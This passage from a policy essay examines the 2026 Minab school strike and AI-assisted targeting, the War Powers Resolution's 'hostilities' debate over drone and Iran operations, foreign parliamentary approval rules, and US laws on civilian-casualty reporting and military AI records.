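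Lawfare argues that the problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports this view, since American forces reportedly hit it because they had used an outdated map. An officer compiling the Minab list by hand from the same database could also have included the school. AI may still have made the mistake more likely if its pace left staff too little time to check this target. Klare reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI after seeing damage to civilian facilities, but they could not tell from the damage whether the error came from software, a database or a tired analyst.

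The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since people normally approve each target, but he was giving his opinion rather than describing records he had seen.

More automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to check proposed targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The play area and the school's website would have been easy to find. But if CNN's sources are right, the system was already producing warnings and commanders ignored them. Another alert would help only if someone had to resolve it before approving the target.

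### The unpublished investigation

A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Central Command then kept it for review. On July 13 the 25 senators asked for the complete findings within a week, along with an unclassified version for the public, but did not get them.

On October 15 Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the report would not come out before the November 3 midterm elections. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. An analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the administration did not want to remind voters of the deaths. The timing makes that plausible, but the election cannot fully explain the delay, because no release had been reported by early December. On November 17, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's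 Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still relied on "the available evidence" to assess the strike's legality.

The details matter most for deciding whether anyone broke the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. A war crime is harder to establish. Just Security's analysis concluded that a database error falls well short of intentionally attacking civilians, and that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label. But Amnesty International (2026) said that a reckless attack that failed to distinguish civilians should also be investigated as a war crime.

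CNN's later report about bypassed warnings strengthens the case for recklessness. It does not prove that any commander knew about the school, because a warning that information is old does not show what has changed. The UN mission nevertheless concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

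American military law has a charge that is easier to prove, dereliction of duty, which covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect. A prosecutor would still have to show which person had the duty to update or check the entry and failed to. Outsiders cannot show this without access to the investigation or the software's records of who dismissed each warning.

### Why this strike became so visible

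The many witnesses in Minab included parents, rescuers, hospital staff and surviving children, but few could speak freely. Amnesty International could not reach witnesses or families directly and relied on three people who knew the town. A resident told the Associated Press that families feared retribution, and the authorities reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media.

The Iranian government silenced these witnesses but publicized the deaths. State television broadcast the funeral and drone footage of rows of small graves. The resident said that parents had to attend, whatever their religion or ethnicity. Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number 168, and the country's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". In Pakistan and Yemen, by contrast, governments friendly to the United States had helped to hide American strikes. Because the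 publicity about Minab came from an enemy government, Americans could easily dismiss the deaths as propaganda until independent evidence appeared.

That evidence came from sources Iran did not control. Planet Labs restricted its satellite images too late to hide the damage of February 28. Airwars supplied the names, and anonymous American officials the rest, including the preliminary finding, the 2019 note and the ignored warnings. Without the officials, outsiders might have shown that an American missile hit the school, but they could hardly have learned why.

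Few strikes have all the features that brought Minab to public attention. The school was a fixed building with a long history in satellite images, more than 150 people died there at once, and both the enemy government and American insiders wanted the story told. A missile that killed one family in an ordinary house would attract far less attention, even if the same kind of database error had caused it. American forces hit thousands of other targets, so the publicity about Minab is weak evidence of how many smaller mistakes remain unknown.

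The official consequences have been limited so far. The military changed its targeting software, and a Senate committee voted to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he hands over the report. In September Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, partly over his cuts to civilian protection, and cited the school strike. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services Committee, said Congress had not received enough information and expected a full report. The strike may also have cost Republicans votes in November, but its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the rest of the war.

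## When force that puts no soldiers at risk needs legislative approval

Reports of deaths can embarrass a government without forcing legislators to vote on the war. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to force a decision. The law requires the president to end unauthorized "hostilities" after 60 days, but it does not define the word. Two administrations have argued that attacks putting few or no Americans in danger do not count as hostilities.

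### How the 60-day limit works

Unless Congress has declared war or authorized the operation, the president must report to it within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The law's 60-day limit starts when the president submits this report or when it is due, whichever comes first, as Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. An unauthorized operation can therefore legally last at most 92 days: two before the report is due, 60 under the limit and 30 for withdrawal.

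Presidents must also report when they send combat-equipped forces into another country or greatly enlarge a force already there, but those reports do not start the 60-day clock. Presidents often describe a report only as "consistent with" the law, which lets them argue later that it did not start the clock.

The time limit applies even if Congress does nothing, which matters because Congress finds it very hard to stop a war by voting. Section 5(c) of the law originally let the two chambers order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, and most lawyers now think section 5(c) is unconstitutional too. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president can continue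 a war with the support of only 34 senators. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* calls this an inversion of the Constitution, which requires a majority of Congress to authorize a war.

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "hostilities". The House committee that drafted the law wrote in its report that it had chosen the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". The committee meant it to cover even a standoff "in which no shots have been fired", as long as fighting was a real and immediate risk. Two years later the State Department gave Congress a narrower definition, in which American units must be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. The two definitions give different answers in some common situations:

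| Situation | House report, 1973 | State Department, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| American and enemy ships fire at each other | Hostilities | Hostilities |
| The ships confront each other and may fire at any moment | Hostilities | At most "imminent hostilities" |
| A drone attacks people who cannot shoot back | Hostilities | Arguably not, because there is no exchange of fire |

### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. NATO soon took over command, but American aircraft and drones kept attacking some targets. Congress had not authorized the operation when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit passed in May.

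The Obama administration did not challenge the law itself. It argued that four factors, listed by Just Security, together meant the operation no longer amounted to hostilities. The mission was limited, with American forces supporting NATO under a United Nations Security Council resolution. Those forces faced little danger because there were no ground troops and the Libyans had no effective way to threaten aircraft. The absence of ground troops also made escalation unlikely. Finally, the United States was using limited means, mainly attacks on air defenses and occasional Predator drone strikes.

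The State Department's legal adviser defended this view, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which normally has the last word on legal questions inside the executive branch, disagreed. OLC had earlier approved the start of the operation on different grounds, writing in an opinion dated April 1, 2011, that the Constitution requires advance approval from Congress only for prolonged and substantial fighting, "typically involving exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk". The danger to soldiers therefore affected both whether the president could start the operation alone and whether the 60-day limit applied to it, so a weapon that keeps soldiers safe strengthens the president's case on both questions.

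Congress did not settle whether the Libya operation constituted hostilities. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that it did, including its drone strikes. In June the House voted against authorizing the operation and, the same day, rejected a bill to stop paying for the air strikes. The bombing continued until Gaddafi's death in October.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

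In September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. By November 3, sixty days after the first notice to Congress, the strikes had killed 64 people, according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits*. A senior official said that day that the strikes could continue because "even at its broadest" the law "has been understood to apply to placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans.

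This official relied on only one of the factors that the Obama administration had combined to justify its position on Libya. The boat campaign was not in support of NATO under a UN mandate. The new argument also has no obvious limit of time or scale. Under the Obama administration's reasoning, a campaign could become hostilities if the mission grew or the bombing intensified, even with no ground troops. If only danger to American personnel counts, a president can keep killing people for years, provided that the drones and the ships launching them stay out of the enemy's range.

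The campaign has since gone on for more than a year. By December 1, 2026, it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). A strike the day before had killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). About 185 of the deaths, roughly three-quarters, came after the 60-day date, by which the law required the president to end the strikes if they were hostilities.

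### What the law's text and history support

Critics cite the 1973 House report, under which a confrontation without gunfire can count as hostilities. They argue that blowing up dozens of boats surely counts too. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, adds that the Constitution's framers gave the president a limited power to defend the country and did not exempt attacks that are safe for the attacker.

The administration's defenders can point instead to the word "introducing." The law covers introducing American armed forces into hostilities, and a sailor who launches a drone from a distant ship has arguably not been introduced into them. But the law elsewhere defines "introduction" to include assigning American personnel to coordinate or accompany a foreign army in combat. Those personnel may never fire a weapon, so the law does not seem to require that Americans themselves exchange fire with an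 enemy.

The administration's own conduct is harder to explain. It reported the first boat strike to Congress in September 2025. The attack did not put combat-equipped troops into a foreign country or enlarge a force already in one, so Just Security argues that the only possible reason to report it was that it involved hostilities. Two months later the administration said that the same kind of attack in the same waters did not involve hostilities. It could reply that it had reported the first strike out of caution, but it would still have to explain which reporting requirement it thought might apply.

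FCNL also points to earlier reports of attacks that put few Americans at risk, such as President Clinton's 1998 strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan. These reports are weaker evidence, because a president may report an attack inside a foreign country for other reasons. Another of its examples, the 2016 strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen, followed missile attacks on American ships, so American sailors had been in danger.

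Both chambers of Congress later passed resolutions that classed two operations as hostilities. The first, in 2019, covered the refueling of Saudi-led coalition aircraft bombing Yemen, and the second, in 2020, covered the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both, so neither became law. The resolutions show how majorities at the time understood the term, but an earlier Congress had written it into law.

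The Soleimani case also shows a practical weakness in the argument about danger. The drone's crew was safe, but Iran's retaliation at Al Asad Air Base injured more than 100 Americans. A test based only on the risk to the people launching an attack leaves out the risk to everyone the enemy can reach afterward.

The critics interpret what Congress meant in 1973 more accurately, but the administration can cite a long record of narrower definitions from both parties, which Congress has never successfully overruled.

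### The Iran war and the ceasefire argument

In the Iran war of 2026, the administration could not claim that American forces were out of danger, because 13 service members had died by the April ceasefire. In a letter to Congress on May 1, the day the 60-day period ended, Trump accepted that hostilities had begun on February 28. He argued instead that they had "terminated" with the ceasefire he ordered on April 7, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

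According to the letter, there had been no exchange of fire since April 7. But the United States had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 a Navy destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged cargo ship and disabled it. On May 4 American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The country's top military officer said these clashes were "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", a test that does not appear in the law. A month later, government watchdogs announced a review that the law requires once a conflict has passed 60 days. Officials were still saying that hostilities had ended (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*).

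Lawyers call a related tactic "salami slicing", in which a president treats each clash as a separate episode, starting a new clock with each report and stopping it when the shooting ends. One attack a week for a year would then start 52 clocks, none of which would run for more than a day or two. The Reagan administration did this with crewed warships during its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, and sometimes told Congress that it considered "the matter closed". The Biden administration did it with air strikes on Iranian-backed militias. Short drone strikes suit this tactic well, but presidents developed it without drones.

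On June 23 the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Unlike the resolutions vetoed in 2019 and 2020, this was a concurrent resolution, the first under the 1973 law to pass both chambers (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*). The White House dismissed it, saying that it had not gone to the president and that the ceasefire had left no hostilities to withdraw from. In making the second argument, the administration used its own definition of "hostilities" to avoid a direct instruction from Congress. The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been legally binding. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that two Republicans switched sides and said they wanted to give negotiations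 room.

The ceasefire collapsed in July. After Iran attacked commercial ships, American forces launched new strikes on July 7. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10, which opened a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). A conservative critic quoted in Wilkins's *‘Not How It Works’* (2026) objected that the law doesn't give a president a "free" 60 days. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the administration's theory let a president "extinguish the war powers clock" whenever it became inconvenient. Hegseth answered that the Constitution already gave the president all the authority he needed.

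Murkowski also asked whether approving the $87.6 billion the administration wanted for the war could itself count as authorization. IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that she cited a Justice Department opinion on the 1999 Kosovo war. The opinion held that Congress could satisfy the law by funding a war, even if the funding bill did not explicitly authorize it. Hegseth said he would ask his lawyers. If the opinion is right, a senator who votes to resupply troops already in danger may also be authorizing the war.

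Even on the administration's second count, the 60 days ran out in early September. The House passed another withdrawal resolution on September 15, but the Senate has defeated two attempts since then:

| Senate vote in 2026 | For | Against | Republicans in favor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | 50 | 48 | 4 | Zengerle |
| September 24 | 49 | 50 | 4 | CBS News |
| November 19 | 48 | 51 | 3 | Project Euthyna |

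Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports that the November resolution exempted forces needed to defend the United States or its allies against an imminent attack. Republicans defeated it weeks after midterm losses that The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* describes as largely tied to the war. However, the senators elected in those midterms do not take their seats until January. DeCamp points out that the June resolution still stands because none of the later votes repealed it.

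By December 4 the blockade had redirected at least 163 vessels, and Trump was arguing that the United States didn't need to resume military action or make a deal, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. American forces had destroyed an Iranian mine-laying boat on November 29 and another on December 3. Both boats were uncrewed, so no one aboard could be killed or return fire. The House's 1973 definition of hostilities would still cover these clashes as part of a dangerous confrontation, but the State Department's might not.

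The Iran war shows that a president can evade the 60-day limit even in a war that kills American soldiers. Uncrewed weapons give presidents another argument for doing so, which is convenient because it does not require even a temporary ceasefire.

### Why courts have not settled the question

Courts have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the 60-day limit without deciding what "hostilities" means. Judges often called the dispute a political question, particularly when Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Anderson thinks this obstacle has weakened, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that courts must decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. The June resolution may weaken it further, because both chambers have now opposed the war by majority vote.

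The other obstacle is standing, the rule that people can sue only if the disputed action injures them personally. Members of Congress usually fail this test. Anderson considers service members the best candidates to sue, because courts allowed soldiers facing deployment to bring such cases during the Vietnam War.

A drone campaign puts few American soldiers in danger who could sue to challenge it. Its operators may never leave the United States, and the people in greatest danger are foreigners in a boat or a distant village. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed a case brought by Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer who argued that the war against Islamic State was unauthorized and made him violate his oath. The judge ruled that this injury did not give him standing. A drone pilot in Nevada would probably lack standing too. Remote weapons may therefore protect a president from lawsuits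 as well as from the political damage that soldiers' deaths cause.

### Whether casualties move Congress

Congress can react strongly to American deaths. After militiamen killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu in October 1993, it barred most spending on the Somalia mission after March 31, 1994. President Clinton had already chosen that date for the withdrawal, so the vote mainly held him to his promise.

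For *Responding to War on Capitol Hill* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen coded more than 7,500 House floor speeches about the Iraq war. Members' reactions to the national death toll depended on their party, but members of both parties became more critical of the war when soldiers from their own constituencies died. Democrats from places with heavy losses were also more likely than other Democrats to vote against the war.

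The local effect is good evidence that deaths influence legislators directly, since party leaders and the national news were the same for everyone. It also supports an indirect effect that Berinsky's experiment could not detect, where politicians react to funerals and voters then follow the politicians. However, a speech is less politically risky for a member than a vote, and the finding about votes concerned only Democrats, most of whom already had reason to oppose a Republican president's war.

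In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Kriner found that American military operations tended to end sooner when members of Congress challenged them through hearings, speeches and votes, even though Congress almost never passed a law ending one. These challenges led presidents to expect more political damage if they continued. Some of this pattern may arise because members are more likely to attack an operation that is already going badly and that the president would soon have ended anyway.

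These studies suggest that remote force removes one of the few pressures on Congress that can cross party lines, since a boat strike leads to no funerals in members' districts. The Senate's votes cast doubt on how strong that pressure is. In October 2025, when no American had died in the boat strikes, a resolution to stop them failed by 48 votes to 51. The Iran resolution failed by the same margin in November 2026, after at least 21 American deaths. Support for withdrawal fell by two votes between June and November, while the official toll of the Iran war rose.

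Differences in party loyalty probably explain these votes better than casualties do. But 21 American deaths are too few for most senators to have lost a constituent, so the Iran war is a weak test of how local deaths affect votes. The comparison also cannot show how senators would vote in a war that killed thousands of Americans.

### Germany's rule about soldiers taking part

In Germany, the need for legislative approval depends on whether soldiers take part in armed operations, whatever danger they face. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before sending armed forces into such operations. A 2005 law sets out the procedure and requires a vote if German soldiers are involved in armed operations or the government expects them to be. The Bundestag can approve or reject a request but cannot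 amend it, and it can later withdraw its approval.

In 2008, the court ruled that soldiers can be "involved" in an armed operation without carrying weapons, for example by supplying information that guides an attack or by giving orders to fire. The case concerned German crews who had flown in NATO radar planes monitoring the airspace over Turkey during the Iraq war of 2003. The planes were unarmed, but the court held that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval first.

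That reasoning seems to cover a drone crew in Germany, because its members would be using force themselves. It probably also covers an officer who orders the launch of an autonomous weapon, although no German court has decided such a case. In 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee approved money to arm German drones, so the question may come up in practice.

The rule has an exception for emergencies, when the government can act first and ask for approval as soon as possible. In 2015 the court considered a 2011 mission in which armed German soldiers evacuated people from Libya within hours. It held that the Bundestag's right of approval applies even to small operations, but that the government need not seek approval for one that ends before parliament can vote. The government must still inform the Bundestag. A drone strike may last minutes, so a government that could credibly claim an emergency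 might never face a vote on it. Repeated strikes would be much harder to present as separate emergencies.

German mandates also state the maximum number of soldiers the government may send. A limit of 500 soldiers once gave parliament a rough idea of how much force it was approving. If each soldier can supervise many autonomous weapons, the government could expand the operation without reaching the limit. The law offers some protection because the request must also describe the forces' capabilities, but the law sets no maximum number of machines.

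### Britain and the killing of Reyaad Khan

No British law requires Parliament to vote before ministers use force. They can act under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged personally to the monarch. After the House of Commons voted on the invasion of Iraq in 2003, governments came to accept a convention that the House should have a chance to debate military action beforehand. The Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own rules, describes the convention as applying "before troops were committed" and makes an exception for emergencies.

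The convention has sometimes restrained ministers. In August 2013 the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that would have opened the way to strikes on Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. In September 2014 the Commons approved air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, but the motion excluded Syria.

On August 21, 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old Islamic State fighter from Cardiff, near the Syrian city of Raqqa. The strike also killed two other fighters, one of them British. Parliament had not approved military action in Syria. On September 7, Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons about the strike. He said that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain, that the government had acted in self-defense, and that the strike was separate from the campaign against Islamic State.

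Cameron relied on the threat and did not argue that drones fall outside the convention. A piloted aircraft could have carried out the same attack under the same exception. But the drone made the decision easier, because it could watch Khan for a long time without putting a pilot at risk of capture and a terrible death. The strike also committed no troops to Syria in the ordinary sense, so if ministers had needed another argument, they could have argued that the convention's wording did not cover it.

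Later governments have also relied on the exception when using crewed aircraft. British jets attacked Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018 and the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024, both times without a prior Commons vote. In Britain, as in the United States, governments that wanted to avoid a vote have been able to do so without using uncrewed weapons.

### Whether these rules reach uncrewed force

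A rule tied to troops can still cover a drone strike, depending on what it asks about the troops:

| Rule | What matters | A strike by a drone crew at home | Easiest way to avoid a vote or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration's reading of US law | Danger to American service members | Not covered | Attack from out of reach |
| House report of 1973 | Fighting, or a clear danger of it | Covered | Claim that hostilities have ended |
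| German law | Soldiers' involvement in armed operations | Probably covered | Act in an emergency that ends quickly |
| British convention | Commitment of troops | Uncertain | Claim an emergency |

The administration's reading is the only one under which fewer operations need congressional approval as weapons get better at protecting their users. If it is correct, Congress loses its say over a campaign when the risk to soldiers has disappeared, and with it much of the public's reason to pay attention.

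Congress could define hostilities in a way that does not depend on risk to American forces. The National Security Powers Act, introduced by Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders in 2021, would have counted any use of lethal force by or against American forces as hostilities, even if it was remote or intermittent. That wording addresses both the argument about boats and the practice of treating one war as a series of separate episodes. The bill would also have shortened the time limit to 20 days and automatically cut off funding afterward. It did not pass, and the president would almost certainly veto a similar bill now.

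A broad definition might force Congress to vote on minor clashes, such as a ship shooting down one approaching drone, and members could start approving them out of habit. A president who wanted to strike a fleeting target might also fear that a legislature would take too long, although a 20-day limit would leave time for the strike. The funding cutoff probably matters more than the definition, because Trump continued the Iran war after both chambers had told him to stop.

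Rules about armed forces may also fail to cover attacks by intelligence agencies. In 1973 Senator Thomas Eagleton proposed extending the War Powers Resolution to CIA paramilitary operations, but the Senate rejected his amendment. The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan therefore never triggered the resolution's 60-day limit, regardless of how many people it killed.

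## What legislatures can require militaries to disclose

A legislature that cannot end a military operation may still be able to find out what the operation did. It can require the armed forces to keep internal records, send classified reports to a few committees, or publish information. Internal records help only if an investigator later reads them. Classified reports let committee members question officials, but voters learn little from them. Only public reports let reporters, monitoring groups and the families of the dead compare the official account with their own.

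### Orders and laws on death tolls

On July 1, 2016, the Obama administration published its disputed totals for drone strikes and issued an executive order on civilian casualties. The order told the director of national intelligence, who oversees the CIA and other intelligence agencies, to publish a yearly summary of strikes on terrorists outside the main war zones. The summary had to give the number of strikes and of combatants and non-combatants killed, and explain in general terms why outside groups had different figures. The summary for 2016 reported 53 strikes, 431 to 441 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death. Like the July totals, it did not list individual strikes.

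A president can revoke an executive order without Congress. The Trump administration skipped the casualty summary due in May 2018, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the section requiring it. The rest of the order remained in force, including its instructions to investigate civilian deaths and acknowledge responsibility for them. The White House called the reporting rule superfluous, which was partly true, because a law passed in 2017 already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. But that law covered only the military, so it did not replace the figures for CIA strikes.

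For military strikes, the law asks for more than the order did. The Pentagon has to list each operation that it has confirmed or reasonably suspects caused civilian casualties, with the date, the place and an estimate of the dead and injured. It can put sensitive details in a classified annex. The first five reports gave these totals:

| Year of the operations | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
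|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 499 | 169 |
| 2018 | 120 | 65 |
| 2019 | 132 | 91 |
| 2020 | 23 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 | 5 |

Most of the decline came after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa ended in 2017, so it is weak evidence that the military had become more careful. The totals include only reports that military reviewers judged credible, although the phrase "reasonably suspects" would seem to cover many more. The Kabul drone strike caused ten of the 12 deaths in 2021, and the official total might have been lower without journalists. A reporting law can make the military publish its conclusions, but their accuracy depends on the quality of its investigations.

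A parliament can also ask about civilian deaths and get a wrong answer. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month the Dutch defense minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes. The coalition later admitted the civilian deaths but did not name the country responsible. The Dutch government admitted its role only in November 2019, after two Dutch news organizations had identified it.

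### The people who investigate civilian harm

Good investigations need staff. *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Finkelstein and Kittrie, 2025) traces the Pentagon's civilian harm program to 2017, when Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, ordered a review of civilian casualties in the war against Islamic State. The review found that the toll was higher than the United States had recognized and that commanders lacked the resources and procedures to strike accurately.

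Lloyd Austin's 2022 action plan created new civilian harm positions in the military's operational commands. Congress wrote a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Its staff were to help commanders apply the policy and study what went wrong in earlier operations.

By March 2025, news reports said that Hegseth was moving to close both the program and the center. The administration wanted to cut 8 percent from defense programs outside 17 priorities, and Hegseth was looking for savings in work that did not make the military more lethal. Finkelstein and Kittrie, both law professors, defended the program in terms that might appeal to him. They argued that a strike on the wrong target wastes a munition, leaves the real target alive and helps the enemy recruit. They conceded that the program's guidance could restrict soldiers too much if commanders misunderstood it.

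Their argument did not prevent the cuts. Just Security reports that the program's resources have fallen drastically since early 2025, though its legal and policy framework formally remains in place. Congress can require an office to exist without ensuring that it has enough staff to do its work.

Staff cuts can distort a reported death toll. Suppose that 20 investigators each finish ten cases a year, and that half of the cases are real strikes that killed two civilians each. The office will report 200 deaths a year. If 18 investigators leave and nothing else changes, it will report 20. A reader could mistake this for a 90 percent improvement in how the military protects civilians. Publishing the number of unexamined cases beside the death toll would expose the error.

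Some members of Congress want to rebuild the program. Senator Mark Kelly's bill on military AI would legally require a civilian harm office on the defense secretary's policy staff. One section of the Senate's annual defense bill calls for a report on how far the Pentagon has carried out its own civilian harm instruction. Another concerns notifying Congress of troops wounded in combat, which could help prevent a repeat of the silence about injuries in Jordan.

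Inspectors general offer a partial alternative. Once a large overseas operation has lasted 60 days, the law requires them to report on it every quarter, and they publish unclassified versions of these reports. They are more independent than the command that carried out the strikes, but they must rely heavily on its records. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining sensitive operations, but must tell Congress when he does.

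### Travel money and the Minab report

Congress often withholds money when officials ignore a request for information. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defense authorization bill that the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee sent to the full chamber in June, would bar Hegseth's office from spending more than 25 percent of its fiscal 2027 travel budget until he met seven conditions.

One condition is that he give the Armed Services Committees the unredacted investigation of the Minab school strike, with its supporting documents. It also covers three American strikes in Yemen in April 2025. According to Houthi figures in AP (2026), a strike on a port killed at least 70 people and wounded more than 170, and another on a house in Sanaa killed at least four. The bill describes the third target as barracks warehouses hit on April 28. This was probably the strike that the Houthis say killed 68 African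 migrants in a detention center that day. All three strikes were more than a year old when the committee wrote the bill.

Congress is also threatening to withhold money unless it receives unedited video of the strikes on alleged drug boats. Four more conditions concern duties that existing laws already impose, such as an overdue report on aid to Ukraine. Congress is therefore making the threat partly because its earlier reporting laws did not work.

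The timing could make the threat effective. The fiscal year began on October 1, so an office that spent its travel money evenly would spend a quarter of it by the end of December. Congress usually passes the final defense bill in December or January. But the limit applies only to travel money available to Hegseth's own office, so it may not cover his flights on Air Force aircraft if the Air Force pays for them.

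The previous year's defense act withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until he gave the committees unedited boat-strike video. The new bill would withhold three-quarters and again require video, which suggests the first attempt did not satisfy the Senate committee. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) interprets the threat to Hegseth's budget as a sign of frustration in both parties. The size of the new penalty is a better sign of frustration than the method, which is fairly routine. The same bill would withhold 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's travel money until he briefs Congress on a delayed laboratory building.

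Even if Hegseth met every condition, the public might see none of the material, because the bill requires him to send it only to committees. Voters would then have to rely on politicians' accounts of it, as they did after the first boat strike. In December 2025 members of Congress watched the video of the second missile killing the two survivors. Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two people in clear distress with no means of getting away. Tom Cotton, a Republican, said they had been trying to right the boat so that they could carry on. Hegseth refused to release the full video, so voters could not judge which description was accurate, and most would probably have trusted the politician from their own party.

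The travel limit has not yet become law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Senate committee approved the bill 18 to 9. On July 14 a motion to move it toward debate on the Senate floor got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. On July 22 the House passed its own version 216 to 212. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also limited the office's travel funds, so the idea has some support in both chambers.

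In September, the government watchdog POGO (2026) reported that the two chambers were about to negotiate a final version of the defense bill. The Senate could negotiate from its committee's text without first passing a bill. On December 1, in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026) was still urging Congress to use the defense bill to end the boat strikes. No final act had appeared by early December, and negotiators could still weaken or drop the travel limit.

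### What the 2026 bills on military AI would reveal

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The bills would affect what anyone could learn after a strike, though most of the debate about them concerns how much control people should keep over weapons. The table, based on Just Security's comparison, lists the most useful record each bill would create and a gap that could remain.

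| Sponsors | Most useful record | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Monitoring and incident reports for AI systems | Harm from a system that worked as designed |
| Adam Schiff | The commander accountable for an attack, and a repository of incidents and failures | One commander may answer for a whole class of attacks |
| Elissa Slotkin | Little, because the bill mainly bans certain uses | Most strikes using permitted software |
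| Kirsten Gillibrand | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses | The Pentagon could delay telling Congress about some capabilities |
| Mark Kelly | Records of targeting decisions | The records may be too thin to reconstruct a decision |

The bills mostly require internal records. Some also require reports or notices to Congress, but chiefly about AI systems and how they perform. Coons and Reed, for example, would exempt some closely supervised weapons from legal and review requirements if the Pentagon notified Congress of their intended use and Congress did not object. Members would learn from such a notice that a weapon was coming into use, but not what it later hit. None of the provisions that Just Security describes would require a public report on a particular strike.

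Kelly's bill would probably help most with a case like Minab. If the targeting records were complete, an investigator could find the old database entry, the analyst who accepted it and any warnings that users had bypassed. Schiff's bill would identify a commander accountable for the attack. It also requires the military to distinguish the actions of people from those of machines, which could help establish whether the software or a person proposed the school as a target.

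If the military records only technical failures, the incident repositories might miss Minab, because the targeting software may have worked as designed. Just Security points out that few of the bills require anyone to monitor civilian harm or mistakes caused by people trusting AI too much, and none requires a review after AI has contributed to civilian deaths. A simple remedy would be to require an entry for every credible report of civilian deaths, whatever the suspected cause.

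Both chambers have included some of these ideas in their defense bills. The Senate version would create a repository of failures by autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version would create a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that helps plan operations and choose targets, and require that software to be auditable and traceable.

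In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls that extension a "big change." He says many specialists check one another in conventional planning, while how an AI system reaches a decision is almost impossible to understand. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favors oversight but worries that Congress will not loosen its restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. His concern applies more to bans than to record-keeping, because software can save a record without delaying a commander.

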